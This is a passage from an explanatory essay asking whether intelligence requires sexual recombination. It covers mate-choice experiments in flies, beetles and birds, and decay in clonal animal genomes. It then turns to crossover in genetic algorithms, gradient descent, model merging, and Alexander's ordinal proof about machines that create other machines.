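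Experiments on beetles support the idea that competition for mates removes harmful mutations. *Sexual selection purges mutation load, but not overall genetic diversity, decreasing vulnerability to extinction* describes beetle lines bred for 156 generations. In some lines each female had one assigned male, while in others five males competed for each female. The lines with competition had fewer harmful mutations.

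The hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people should be healthier, more fertile and more attractive to mates. The evidence is mixed. In 2009, Rosalind Arden, Miller and colleagues reported that American veterans with higher intelligence scores had slightly better sperm, but the correlations were below 0.2, and a smaller study by Tara DeLecce and colleagues in 2020 found no relationship. People in many countries say they want an intelligent partner. But in 2021, Julie Driebe and colleagues compared men's intelligence test scores with women's reactions to them in videos and at speed-dating events. They found that women could detect intelligence to some extent but did not find more intelligent men more attractive.

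Sex differences are another difficulty for the sexual selection hypothesis. Peahens choose their mates, and only peacocks have long tails. If women had chosen clever men in the same way, men should be much more intelligent than women, yet average scores on general intelligence tests differ little, if at all. Miller replies that men are choosy too, because human fathers often invest years in their children, and that it takes intelligence to judge intelligence. He may be right, but the hypothesis is then compatible with either a large sex difference or none, which makes it harder to test.

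Rival explanations for the growth of the human brain include the demands of finding food and of living in groups. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner built a mathematical model of how much energy it benefits an individual to spend on a brain. The model produced a human-sized brain when about 60 per cent of the challenges people faced came from their environment, 30 per cent required cooperation and 10 per cent came from competition between groups. It didn't include mate choice, so it can't rule out Miller's explanation, but it suggests that evolution could have produced brains as large as ours without mate choice.

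Even if Miller is right about our ancestors, mate choice is only one of several pressures that can favour intelligence. It would be required for intelligence to arise only if none of the others could have produced the same result.

### Fruit flies without rivals

Biologists can't experiment on human evolution, but they can prevent mate choice in insects and observe how later generations change. Hollis and Kawecki, in *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection* (2014), did this with fruit flies for over 100 generations. They divided a laboratory population into six populations of 200 flies each. In three, they paired every female with one random male. In the other three, they put five females with five males, so males had to compete and females could choose.

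The males from the monogamous populations were just as active as the others, and mated as quickly when alone with a receptive female. But when there was one receptive female and five unwilling ones that had already mated, the typical monogamous male took 19 minutes, or 75 per cent, longer to mate. Both kinds of male courted equally hard and improved with experience. But after 20 minutes, 88 per cent of the courting males from the competitive populations were courting the receptive female, compared with 62 per cent of the monogamous ones.

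Hollis and Kawecki then tested learning unrelated to courtship. They exposed groups of flies to one smell while shaking them and to another without shaking, and an hour later let them choose between the two. About 71 per cent of males from the competitive populations avoided the smell paired with shaking, compared with about 59 per cent of males from the monogamous populations. Males from both regimes had reacted equally to the smells before training, so the difference was probably in learning rather than sense of smell.

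The females' learning didn't decline, although they had also gone 100 generations without choosing a mate. Learning must have had some other use for them, perhaps in competing for food or for places to lay eggs. Hollis and Kawecki can't tell whether the males declined because learning has drawbacks and selection favoured males with less of it, or because mutations accumulated once selection had stopped removing them. Hollis told Science News, in *Rivalry helps fruit flies maintain brainpower*, that the results don't mean "monogamy makes men dumb". Primate and bat species in which males compete less for mates tend to put more resources into their brains.

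A more important limit for this question is that both groups of flies reproduced sexually throughout, so the experiment removed competition and mate choice but not recombination. The result is evidence that rivalry can preserve an ability, but it doesn't show what would happen to learning in flies that cloned themselves.

### Later tests in beetles and birds

Other biologists bred seed beetles with and without competition for mates for 35 generations, then gave them the same search task three times in a row. Males from the competitive lines were better at finding mates but didn't learn faster than the monogamous males. Females from the competitive lines showed no improvement in finding seeds to lay eggs on, and some signs of poorer learning. Sexual selection seems to have improved a particular skill in one sex, which falls well short of the effect Miller's hypothesis requires.

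Work on birds gives Miller more support. In 2019 Jiani Chen and colleagues let female budgerigars choose between two males, then trained the rejected males to open puzzle boxes containing food. Many females changed their preference after watching them do it. *An integrative measure of cognitive performance, but not individual task performance, is linked to male reproductive output in budgerigars* found that males with higher combined scores on several tests had more young that survived to leave the nest. It cites similar results for house sparrows that solve problems and New Zealand robins with accurate memories.

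Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, analysed more than ten years of breeding records and found instead that lower-scoring birds produced more fledglings each year. Fledgling counts are an imperfect test of mate choice anyway, because a clever father may just be better at finding food for his chicks.

### Behaviour in animals that clone themselves

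A few animal species have lost both recombination and rivalry. The Amazon molly, a small fish from the Gulf coast of Mexico and Texas, is an all-female species. *Differences in Parasite Infection Status and Behavior Between a Clonal Fish and Her Sexually Reproducing Heterospecifics* explains that a female must mate with a male of a related species because sperm triggers the development of her eggs, but the embryo excludes his DNA. Each daughter is a genetic copy of her mother.

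Amber Makowicz and colleagues reported in 2016 that Amazon mollies can distinguish their own clonal sisters from females of other clones, and that they attack their sisters less. In a 2022 study, Kate Laskowski and colleagues tracked newborn mollies for ten weeks and found consistent differences in activity between genetically identical fish from the first day. Neither study compares the mollies' ability to learn with that of their sexual relatives. Such a comparison would be a useful addition to the fly experiment, but the results would be hard to relate because female flies didn't get worse at learning and there are no male Amazon mollies to test.

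Several North American species of whiptail lizard are also all female, and their eggs develop without sperm. Researchers have studied their mating behaviour much more than their learning. David Crews and colleagues found that females of one species take turns courting and mounting each other as males would, and that this leads them to lay more eggs. The lizards have evidently kept brain circuits for male courtship.

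The marbled crayfish is a much more recent clone. It appeared in the German aquarium trade in the 1990s, apparently descended from a single female of a sexual American species, and has since spread through lakes and rivers as far as Madagascar. Günter Vogt and colleagues reported in 2008 that clones raised together differed in growth and behaviour and sorted themselves into dominant and subordinate animals. The clones are also capable of simple learning. Okada and colleagues showed in 2021 that electric shocks could teach them to change how they respond to light.

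### How far clonal genomes have decayed

Muller's ratchet, the build-up of harmful mutations in a population without recombination, should eventually damage all of a clone's genes, including those that build its brain. Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species* (2026), looked for this damage in the Amazon molly. All Amazon mollies descend from one mating between two species at least 100,000 years ago, although simulations had predicted that the ratchet would drive them to extinction within 10,000 years.

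Geneticists can estimate a gene's decay from the ratio of mutations that alter its protein to silent mutations, which leave the protein unchanged, adjusted for how many of each are possible. Many protein-altering mutations are harmful, so the ratio stays low while selection removes the harmful ones and rises towards 1 as selection weakens.

Ricemeyer and colleagues found that the Amazon molly had accumulated mutations faster than its two parent species, but that this ratio was almost the same in all three. This fits an earlier observation in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet in the diploid Amazon molly* (Loewe and Lamatsch, 2008) that Amazon mollies carry about as many embryos as their sexual sister species.

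Ricemeyer and colleagues attribute the fish's good condition to gene conversion, in which a cell overwrites a stretch of one chromosome with a copy of the matching stretch from its partner. If only one of the two chromosomes has a harmful mutation, conversion can either erase the mutation or duplicate it. Ricemeyer told Refractor (*This all-female fish species reproduces without sex by cloning itself*) that the process is random and can do harm or good, but that it gives natural selection more variants to act on. In the 19 fish the team compared, conversion had restored the original version of a recently mutated site 178,605 times and spread the new version 16,801 times. The mutations most likely to badly damage a protein were the most likely to disappear.

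There is a puzzle about whether gene conversion happens often enough. Kopčak and Hartfield (2026), in *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed to Effectively Purge Deleterious Mutations*, simulated clonal populations of 5,000. Conversion restored their fitness only when it affected each site at a rate of at least 4 × 10⁻⁴ per generation, and most measured rates in nature are between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. The molly's own rate can be roughly estimated. Conversion has affected about 6 per cent of each fish's genome, which over 100,000 years comes to

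$$\frac{0.06}{100{,}000} = 6\times10^{-7}\ \text{per site per year}$$

Assuming one generation a year, that is several hundred times too low, and mollies can breed faster. The estimate misses every conversion that selection has since eliminated, so the true rate must be higher, but it would have to be far higher to close the gap. Ricemeyer and colleagues have good evidence that gene conversion helps, and something else may help too.

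Harmful mutations evidently accumulate at very different rates in different clonal animals. Müller, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate*, compared 579 gene sequences from a clonal whiptail with those of its sexual parent species. The ratio differed significantly in 102 of them and was higher in the clone in 84 of those. For all the sequences combined, it was 0.53 in the clone and 0.30 in the sexual species. Small population size may be part of the cause, since in their simulations clones accumulated harmful mutations faster only if their population was also smaller. Kočí, Röslein and colleagues (2020), in *No evidence for accumulation of deleterious mutations and fitness degradation in clonal fish hybrids*, found no such accumulation in clonal loaches.

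### Why a clone can keep a brain it could not have evolved

A molly's brain grows from the genome in the egg, and the way her mother reproduced doesn't affect how its neurons connect or change with experience. If the copy is accurate, the daughter inherits everything that selection built into her sexual ancestors. The same would be true of a cloned human, who would be much like an identical twin born later.

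Living clonal animals don't show whether a clonal lineage could have evolved such brains without sexual ancestors. Vertebrate brains have been evolving for over 500 million years, but the Amazon molly has been clonal for only about 100,000 years and the marbled crayfish for a few decades. A test would need a lineage that became clonal when its brain was still simple and then evolved a much better one.

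No clonal lineage is known to have evolved a large, flexible brain from a simple one, but this is weak evidence that sex is necessary for doing so. Only about one vertebrate species in a thousand is clonal, and such brains have evolved in perhaps a handful of lineages. Even if sex made no difference to the evolution of brains, we would expect all of those lineages to be sexual.

### The dispute over bdelloid rotifers

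The best-known candidates for an ancient clonal lineage are the bdelloid rotifers, microscopic animals that live in ponds and damp moss. The group is tens of millions of years old and includes hundreds of species, and nobody has confirmed seeing a male in more than three centuries of observation. In 2000, David Mark Welch and Matthew Meselson found that the two copies of some bdelloid genes differed greatly, as they would if they had been accumulating separate mutations for millions of years without sex.

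Later evidence suggests that bdelloids may not be entirely asexual. Kopčak and Hartfield note that some researchers see signs of gene exchange between individuals in one species, *Adineta vaga*. In 2022 Meselson himself, with Veronika Laine and Timothy Sackton, reported genetic evidence of sexual reproduction in another species. If bdelloids do have sex, it must be rare, but even rare sex could slow the ratchet considerably. Bdelloids also pick up genes from bacteria and fungi, which may have given them new genetic material even if they never mate.

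If bdelloid rotifers turn out to be strictly clonal after all, they would show that an animal lineage can survive and split into hundreds of species without sex. But their bodies have only about a thousand cells, and their brains are tiny. The lack of sex doesn't clearly explain this, because their relatives the monogonont rotifers sometimes reproduce sexually and have stayed just as small, with brains about as simple.

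## Whether machines need anything like sexual recombination

When programmers evolve software, the counterpart of sexual recombination is crossover, in which a program mixes two candidate solutions to form a third. Programmers can switch crossover off and measure the effect, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of brains without sex. Whether machines need crossover depends partly on how well search works without it, and partly on whether engineers have other ways to get the benefits that sex gives organisms.

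### Building blocks and the Royal Road

John Holland developed genetic algorithms in the 1960s and 1970s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s. It scores each string and produces more offspring from the better ones, using crossover and occasional random flips of single bits. Holland explained why this should work with the building-block hypothesis: short groups of bits that raise the score spread through the population, and crossover joins them into larger groups that raise it further.

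Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, tested the hypothesis on a Royal Road, a problem designed to suit it. Each string has 64 bits in eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s earns eight points, and an incomplete block earns nothing. Crossover should do well here, because a child can inherit one complete block from each parent.

One experiment compared a genetic algorithm with three hill climbers, which keep a single string and change it one bit at a time. One hill climber flips a random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. Over 200 runs, it found the best string after an average of 6,179 score calculations, while the genetic algorithm needed 61,334. The other two hill climbers changed their string only when doing so raised the score, and neither found the best string within 256,000 calculations. Mitchell and Forrest explain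 in *Fitness Landscapes* that the successful hill climber could wander among strings with equal scores until it happened to complete another block of bits, which raised the score.

The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a new block, its descendants quickly fill the population, and they carry its 0s in the other blocks with them. Crossover between near-identical parents can't supply the missing 1s. Howard and Sheppard (2004) note in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that researchers have proposed several explanations for the failure.

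Mitchell and her colleagues also worked out how fast crossover could be at best. They imagined an algorithm that tries a completely random string each time, recognises any complete block in it, and immediately adds that block to a saved string. For *N* blocks of *K* bits, the approximate numbers of score calculations are

$$\text{hill climber: } 2^K N(\ln N + 0.58) \qquad \text{ideal algorithm: } 2^K(\ln N + 0.58)$$

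The ideal algorithm is *N* times faster because a random string tests every block at once, while flipping one bit tests only one block. It would solve the Royal Road in about 700 calculations. But it requires a definition of a good block in advance, and a real algorithm receives only the score.

They then tried a longer problem with 16 blocks, in which progress raised the score only slightly, so one lucky string couldn't take over as quickly. The genetic algorithm assembled groups of blocks much faster than the hill climber. It completed a group of four about twice as often, though neither completed a group of eight within a million calculations. This suggests crossover is useful when selection is gentle enough to preserve variety.

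In *Towards a Sound Theory of Adaptation for the Simple Genetic Algorithm* (2007), Burjorjee complains that researchers treated the building-block hypothesis as established and counted every success of a genetic algorithm as support for it. He thinks these algorithms are more capable than the hypothesis implies, so flaws in the hypothesis don't show that crossover is useless.

### Problems on which crossover provably helps

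Theorists have since proved that crossover speeds up search on certain problems. The simplest is to find the string of all 1s when the score is the number of 1s. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, proved that crossover at least halves the time this takes. Suppose mutation gives a child a 1 in one position but removes a 1 from another. The child scores the same as its parent, but if the population keeps both strings, crossover between them has a one-in-four chance of producing a string with both 1s.

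Crossover can help much more when the best solution lies across a gap. Suppose the score for a 100-bit string rises until it has 96 1s, collapses for 97 to 99, and is highest at 100. A string with 96 must flip exactly its four 0s and nothing else. If each bit flips with probability 1/100, this happens about once in 260 million attempts. But if two such strings have their 0s in entirely different places, they differ in eight positions, and a child that takes each bit from either parent at random gets all the 1s with probability

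$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{8} = \tfrac{1}{256}$$

The parents must differ enough for this to work. Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener's 2002 proof of the advantage needed crossover to be extremely rare, so that mutation had time to create variety. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, found that crossover can itself maintain variety if the algorithm often mates the two most dissimilar strings. Mutation occasionally produces a more distant pair, and crossover then makes more pairs at that distance, so the population is less likely to lose that variety.

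The largest proven speed-ups from crossover are exponential. In 2005 Jansen and Wegener designed a problem that rewards strings for gathering their 1s into one block. Crossover can then join a string with a block at its left end to one with a block at its right end. In *Crossover Can Guarantee Exponential Speed-Ups in Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Dang, Opris and Sudholt (2023) proved a similar speed-up for problems with two competing goals.

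| Problem | Time without crossover | Time with crossover | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 1s | about 2.7 *n* ln *n* | at most half as long | Population of moderate size that discards duplicates first |
| Gap of width *k* | of order *n*ᵏ | 4ᵏ times a power of *n* | Very rare crossover |
| Gap of width *k*, distant parents | of order *n*ᵏ | at most of order *k*4ᵏ *n* log *n* | Large enough population, with the most distant pair mating often |
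| Joining blocks of 1s | exponential in *n* | at most of order *n*⁴ | A problem built for crossover |
| Two competing goals | exponential in *n* | at most of order *n*³ or *n*⁴ | A problem built for crossover, and mutation that treats all positions and both bit values alike |

The exponential gaps are the strongest evidence here that crossover can be indispensable to blind search. But nobody has shown that designing an intelligent machine is this kind of problem, and an engineer who understood a problem's structure, or a program that learned it, wouldn't have to treat every position alike.

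Crossover doesn't guarantee success even on easy problems. Sudholt cites a proof by Pietro Oliveto and Carsten Witt that one standard genetic algorithm with crossover takes exponential time just to maximise the number of 1s in a string. Its strings have such similar scores that selection barely distinguishes between them. *Diversity-Preserving Exploitation of Crossover* (2025) points out that crossover generally uses up the variety it depends on. The gap problem avoids this because the algorithm stops as soon as crossover succeeds.

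Crossover does not always need a varied population either. *A Tight Runtime Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on OneMax* (2015) analyses an algorithm that keeps only one string of bits. The algorithm makes several heavily mutated copies, picks the best, and crosses it with the original to restore bits that mutation spoiled, so it needs no second parent. When the score is the number of 1s in the string, the algorithm's advantage over mutation alone grows with the string's length.

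### Good individuals and good populations

In *Sex as an Algorithm*, Adi Livnat and Christos Papadimitriou report a general impression that genetic algorithms work much worse in practice than methods without recombination. They find this mysterious, since nearly all complex organisms reproduce sexually. One difficulty is that parts of different solutions often don't fit together. If a program joins the first half of one delivery route to the second half of another, the new route will probably visit some cities twice and miss others. Programmers can design a crossover, or rule for combining solutions, that avoids this. In 2013 Yuichi Nagata and Shigenobu Kobayashi designed one for routes and improved on the best known solutions to several problems with up to 200,000 cities.

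Engineers also want something different from what sex provides. A programmer needs one excellent solution and can keep it unchanged, as many genetic algorithms do with their best strings. A sexual population can't easily do this, because the best animal's offspring inherit only half of its genes. In *Satisfiability and Evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2013) distinguish between finding good individuals and creating good populations. They prove that recombination can spread a trait to a whole population even if the trait requires a complicated combination of genes and gives only a slight advantage. The proof requires the trait to be fairly common already (about one individual in a hundred in a population of 100 million), whereas a programmer could copy the first individual that had it.

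### An error signal for every weight

Most of today's AI systems learn by gradient descent rather than by selection. Training changes a neural network's weights as follows:

1. The network produces an output for some training examples.
2. The program calculates a single number for how wrong the output is.
3. Working backwards through the network, it calculates how a slight change to each weight would change that error.
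4. It moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

The backward calculation takes only about twice as much computation as producing the output, even if the network has billions of weights. Natural selection has no equivalent. An animal's death doesn't show which of its genes were at fault, and a good mutation in a bad genome usually disappears with the rest of that genome.

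The difference can be estimated. Suppose a program changes all *d* weights at random, by a small total distance, and keeps the change only if it reduces the error. On average, a successful random step achieves this fraction of what a gradient step of the same length would:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{d}}$$

With a billion weights, that is about one part in 40,000, and half of all random steps make the error worse. But the formula describes blind search at its least efficient. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues adapted language models with billions of weights to new tasks using just 30 random variants per step and no gradients. This probably works because a model that already has general skills needs changes in relatively few directions. Their method combines all 30 variants in proportion to their scores, which one could describe as recombination with 30 parents.

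Sex partly solves the problem of working out which genes are useful, and gradients solve the same problem for a network's weights. Livnat and Papadimitriou report that, when differences in fitness are small, the standard equations for a sexual population match a known learning algorithm. The frequency of each gene variant grows according to how well it does, on average, with the other genes currently in the population. Recombination therefore lets selection act on genes somewhat separately, which is also why it speeds up progress in MacKay's model. Gradient descent calculates a correction for each weight directly, so it doesn't need to shuffle weights among thousands of networks to identify the useful ones.

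Gradients require a problem in which small changes produce small, measurable effects, which may not be true of a choice between two programs or two chip layouts. Hannun considers genetic algorithms especially useful for searching large sets of discrete options. But they are only one of several methods for this, and he notes that AI researchers mostly chose the structure of their networks by hand or with other kinds of search.

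### Why digital copies do not decay

Muller's ratchet depends on copying errors. Without them, the mutation rate *U* in Haigh's formula is zero, and the whole population stays in the group with the fewest harmful mutations.

Computers make errors, but they can detect them with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file's contents. With a good 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error leaves the number unchanged is about one in 10⁷⁷. If a copy's checksum doesn't match the original, the computer discards the copy and makes another from a backup. Gene conversion in the Amazon molly can spread damage as well as repair it, whereas a checksum identifies which copy is correct.

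Hardware failures are common and do little lasting harm. While training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty equipment. Each time, the engineers restarted from saved versions of the weights, whereas no organism can return to an earlier version of its genome after a harmful mutation.

Errors can still accumulate when one machine teaches another instead of copying itself. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on text written by the previous one. The models gradually lost rare words and facts, then produced nonsense. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the decline stopped if each new model also trained on the original human text and all the earlier models' output. The original text served as a backup, and the models didn't have to exchange weights.

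A machine that kept rewriting its own program could also accumulate faults that its tests did not detect. Restoring a saved version would help only after someone discovered the problem. Better tests would be a more direct remedy than crossover, which would mix faulty programs as readily as good ones.

### How copies pool what they learn

Recombination also brings together useful mutations from separate lineages. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, has described how digital machines combine knowledge in a similar way. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he contrasts "mortal computation" with ordinary computing, which he calls immortal because a program's weights are separate from any particular computer. If the computer breaks, the weights survive and can be used on another.

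Identical copies of a network can therefore learn from different material at the same time:

1. Every copy starts with the same weights.
2. Each copy processes different examples and calculates how its weights should change.
3. The computers average these changes.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them remain identical.

When copies of a neural network split up the training examples and pool what they learn, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as if one copy had processed all the examples. Meta used up to 128 copies of Llama 3.1 405B in this way. A child inherits genes from only two parents and nothing they learned in life, but every copy of the network benefits from what all the others have learned. Useful discoveries made by different copies don't have to compete with each other the way good mutations do in a clonal population.

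In mortal computation, learning would exploit the particular electrical properties of one piece of analogue hardware. This could use far less energy, but the weights would be useless on any other device, and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton suggests passing the knowledge on by distillation, in which a student network learns to give the same answers as its teacher. This is much slower than copying weights. Mortal machines could not copy their weights exactly or easily pool what they had learned, so engineers would have more reason to look for a substitute for sexual recombination. But the machines could still teach one another, as people do, and a factory could keep an exact copy of their hardware design.

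### Dropout and the theory of sex

AI researchers have borrowed one function of sex. A network with many units can memorise its training examples by having each unit rely on the exact behaviour of several others, but it then does badly on new examples. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), by Hinton and four colleagues, introduced a remedy called dropout. For each training example, the program temporarily removes about half of the network's internal units at random. A unit can't depend on particular partners, so it has to learn something useful in many combinations. After training, the network uses all its units, with their outputs scaled down to compensate.

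On a test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the best standard network without dropout made 160 errors. Removing half of the internal units during training cut the errors to about 130, and removing a fifth of the image's pixels as well cut them to about 110. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) later reported improvements in vision, speech recognition, document classification and computational biology.

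The 2012 paper cites mixability, Livnat and Papadimitriou's theory that sex favours genes that work well with many other genes. According to the paper, a function is more robust when an organism can achieve it in several ways, each using only a few genes, than when it depends on one large set. Vasylenko and colleagues credit the theory with helping to motivate a key advance behind the 2012 leap in deep learning.

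The analogy between dropout and sex covers only part of what sex does. Dropout has no parents, offspring or selection, and gradient descent does all the learning. Dropout's success shows that random changes of partner can make parts more robust, but not that animals have sex for this reason. Networks can also be trained without dropout, as Google did in the main training phase of PaLM, a large language model from 2022. A model that sees most of its text only once has less opportunity to memorise it, so a large supply of data can limit memorisation in place of dropout.

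### Merging trained models

Model merging is closer to sex, because it produces one network from the weights of two or more. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of image-recognition models that had started out identical but were then trained differently. The average was often more accurate than the best single model and took no longer to run. Like distant species, which are hard to cross, models trained from separate starting points usually don't merge as well, because the same weight may have a different function in each.

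In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024), Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI merged three language models descended from the same model, one trained in Japanese and two in mathematics. They used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the proportions in which to mix the models' layers. On mathematics problems in Japanese, the original models scored 9.6, 18.4 and 30.0 per cent, and the merged model scored 52.0. The test also required the working to be in Japanese, so the mathematics models' low scores partly reflect the language they answered in. But the merged model clearly had a combination of abilities that no single parent had.

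Sakana's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025), by João Abrantes, Robert Lange and Yujin Tang, addresses which models to combine. Their method has three main features:

- **Crossover points.** The program chooses at random where to divide the weights and how strongly to mix each part, so people don't have to decide in advance which layers belong together.
- **Competition.** Each training example offers a fixed reward, which all the models that solve it must share. A model that solves problems few others can solve therefore survives more easily.
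- **Attraction.** After choosing one parent, the program favours a partner that does well where the first does badly.

Starting from random weights and without using gradients, the method evolved networks that recognised handwritten digits. They did about as well as those from a leading evolutionary method, while using less computation. The method also merged a mathematics model with one trained to carry out tasks such as online shopping. Opris and Antipov's 2026 proof supports choosing dissimilar parents, although it concerns simple strings of bits and measures differences in the bits themselves rather than in what the strings can do.

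These experiments show that merging is useful, especially to someone who has the trained models but not their training data. Someone with the data could train one model on all of it. Developers can also combine the abilities of several models by training another model on their output. For DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025), the company DeepSeek first trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then used text they generated to train a single general model.

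Machines don't need sexual recombination to become more capable or to avoid decay, though it remains a good tool for some searches and can combine related models with little computation. Machines would still progress more slowly if each had to discover everything for itself. Like organisms, they benefit from pooling discoveries, but they can do so by sharing data, weight changes or lessons among any number of partners.

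## A proof that an idealised machine cannot create a smarter one alone

In *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020), the mathematician Samuel Alexander argues that machines need partners. He considers an idealised machine that creates another without help and knows enough about it to trust it completely. He proves that the creator must rank above its creation by one measure of intelligence, so a line of such lone creators can't go on forever. He compares this with a law about sexual reproduction from Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

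### The Knight-Darwin Law

Darwin wrote that "no organic being self-fertilises itself for a perpetuity of generations". He thought every organism's line needs an occasional cross with another individual, though perhaps only at long intervals. Even a plant that normally retains its pollen may release some when a storm damages it. The principle became known as the Knight-Darwin Law, after Darwin and the plant breeder Thomas Andrew Knight. In modern terms, there is no infinite sequence of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next.

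Alexander (2012), in *Infinite graphs in systematic biology, with an application to the species problem*, points out that the biological law is trivially true if life ever ends, because every line of descent would then be finite, even if nothing had ever reproduced sexually. Darwin also knew of apparent exceptions to the law, and bdelloid rotifers may be another. But the result about machines doesn't depend on the biological law, because Alexander borrows only its form and proves the machine version separately.

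### Counting past infinity

Alexander's measure uses ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω (omega), comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and ω·2 comes after all of those.

Counting up through the ordinals can go on forever, but every countdown ends after finitely many steps. Every ordinal below ω is a finite number, so the first step down from ω must land on one. There is no largest finite number, so it could be a million or a trillion, but at most that many steps then remain. A countdown from ω·2 might start by dropping to ω + 1,000. It could then take up to a thousand steps to reach ω, and would next have to drop to a finite number.

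Fractions are different, since 1, ½, ¼ and so on get smaller forever. Scores on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can do the same, so a line of machines could in principle continue forever, with each machine scoring lower than the one before.

### Programs that print programs

Alexander wanted a simple stand-in for a machine that can create machines that can create machines, and so on. He defined a collection of computer programs, which he called notations, by one rule: a program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. The collection contains only the programs that this rule requires. A program that prints nothing satisfies the rule automatically, so the definition has a starting point even though it refers to itself.

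Each notation has a value, which is the smallest ordinal greater than the values of all the programs it prints:

| Program | What it prints | Value |
|---|---|---|
| End | nothing | 0 |
| Print('End') | the program worth 0 | 1 |
| Print('Print('End')') | the program worth 1 | 2 |
| A loop that prints "End", then keeps wrapping its last output in another Print command | programs worth 0, 1, 2 and so on, forever | ω |

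A program that prints the loop has the value ω + 1. A program that prints a copy of itself is not a notation, because its value would have to be greater than itself. For the same reason, no program can print all the notations and nothing else. Such a program would be a notation, so it would have to print itself.

A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program that it *knows* to be a notation. Alexander counts a machine as knowing whatever it would state if told to spend eternity listing the facts it knows, and he assumes that it knows everything that follows logically from those facts. A machine often can't find out whether a program is a notation just by running it. The loop, for example, never stops, so the machine needs an argument that covers everything the loop will ever print.

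Alexander thinks that finding such arguments for larger and larger ordinals takes creativity and the ability to recognise patterns and generalise from them. In an earlier and more formal paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), Alexander conjectures that each jump beyond all previous techniques requires strictly greater intelligence than the one before. The scale also never runs out, because no machine can recognise every notation.

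### The proof

Call a machine truthful if everything it knows is true. Suppose that a truthful machine X creates a truthful machine Y, and that X knows both Y's code and the fact that Y is truthful. The theorem states that X's score is then higher than Y's. The proof goes as follows:

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing every program that it knows to be a notation.
2. Y is itself a program, so some program P prints exactly this list. X knows Y's code and can therefore write P.
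3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that everything P prints is a notation.
4. X can therefore infer that P is a notation too.
5. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every notation Y knows, which is exactly Y's score.
6. X's score must be greater than the value of every notation X knows, including P. It is therefore greater than Y's score.

As a toy example, suppose Y recognised only the programs worth 0, 1 and 2. Its score would be 3. X could write a program that prints those three, which would be worth 3, so X's score would be at least 4.

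One objection is that Y might be too complicated or too fast for X to simulate. Alexander replies that X doesn't have to run Y. X can write P by pasting Y's code into a general program for questioning machines, and can reason about P without running it. Choosing Y's design at random doesn't let X create a smarter machine either. If X knows that Y will be truthful but doesn't know which of several designs Y will have, X must know that all of them are truthful, so X outranks every one.

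Suppose that X₁ creates X₂, which creates X₃, and so on, with each machine working alone and with full knowledge of the one it creates. Their scores are ordinals that decrease with each generation, and a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end, so the line of machines must end too. The descendants could be faster than their ancestors and better at practical tasks for many generations, but their mathematical knowledge would keep shrinking until the line ended.

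Alexander stresses that people who reject his measure of intelligence must still accept that no such line is endless, because the measure does not appear in that conclusion. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, describes a similar result about systems of axioms, which he and Fedor Pakhomov proved in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018). Above a certain basic strength, there is no endless sequence of sound systems in which each proves that the next is right about a broad class of statements. This class includes statements that a particular ordering has no endless descending sequence.

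An endless sequence exists if each system has to prove only that the next is right about simpler statements, such as that a certain program eventually stops. Alexander sets such sequences aside because he assumes that his machines understand the more complex statements. Even these sequences wouldn't let a machine create a smarter one alone. Each system proves that the next is consistent. The next can't prove this about itself, by Gödel's second theorem, so the systems still get weaker.

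### Two creators who keep secrets

The proof fails if X doesn't know all of Y's code. Suppose that X and a second machine, X′, each write part of Y and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust Y, but neither can write the program P. The theorem then doesn't rule out Y scoring higher than both, though it doesn't show that Y would.

This escape is limited if a single machine, X₀, created both X and X′. X₀ may be able to work out the code of everything X and X′ will write, and to infer that Y is truthful because they are. In that case X₀ outranks Y, so Y can be smarter than its parents but not its grandparent. By the same reasoning, no machine in a sealed colony descended from one founder could outrank the founder, whichever machines paired to create it, as long as the founder could predict its code and infer that it was truthful.

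The resemblance to sex is therefore slight. Recombination would help organisms just as much if each parent could read the other's genome, whereas in Alexander's theorem two parents have an advantage over one only if they keep secrets. Merging two trained models, for example, would not be enough if whoever merged them could read both sets of weights. Organisms also don't know their offspring's genetic code or vouch for the truth of their offspring's beliefs, so the theorem can't explain why animals have sex.

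### What the score leaves out

Alexander accepts that a machine could be good at solving problems and poor at ordinals, and that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for his score. He also agrees with the AI researcher Pei Wang that a general intelligence is much more than a set of known mathematical facts. But he argues that a machine with general intelligence should be able to attempt any well-defined task, including the one his score is based on, so the score measures one aspect of its abilities.

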